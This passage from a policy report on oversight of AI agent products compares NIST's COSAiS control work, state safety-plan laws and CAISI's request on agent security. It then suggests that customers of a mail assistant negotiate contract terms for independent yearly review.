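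NIST is also adapting its SP 800-53 catalogue of security controls to AI through a project called COSAiS, which Adversa AI uses as a guide to the kinds of defence an agent should have. This work could eventually matter more to a mail assistant's customers than the Illinois Act, because NIST's procedures for assessing such controls already include examining and testing the system itself. But neither a request for information nor a catalogue obliges a private maker to give anyone access to its system.

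| Measure | Does it reach agent products? | Does it require product evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Only through large frontier developers | Only where the developer's protocols concern the product |
| California and New York safety-plan laws | Only through frontier developers | No clear mechanism for verifying the plans |
| CAISI's request on agent security | Yes | No, it only asks for information |
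| NIST's control overlays for AI | They can | Not from private makers |

A customer can ask for purchase contract terms that go further than these measures. For the mail assistant, the contract could require a yearly review by someone who sells nothing else to the maker. The reviewer would have access to the live settings and the right to give customers the full question table. The maker may refuse, particularly if the customer is small, in which case it would be worth getting its reasons in writing.
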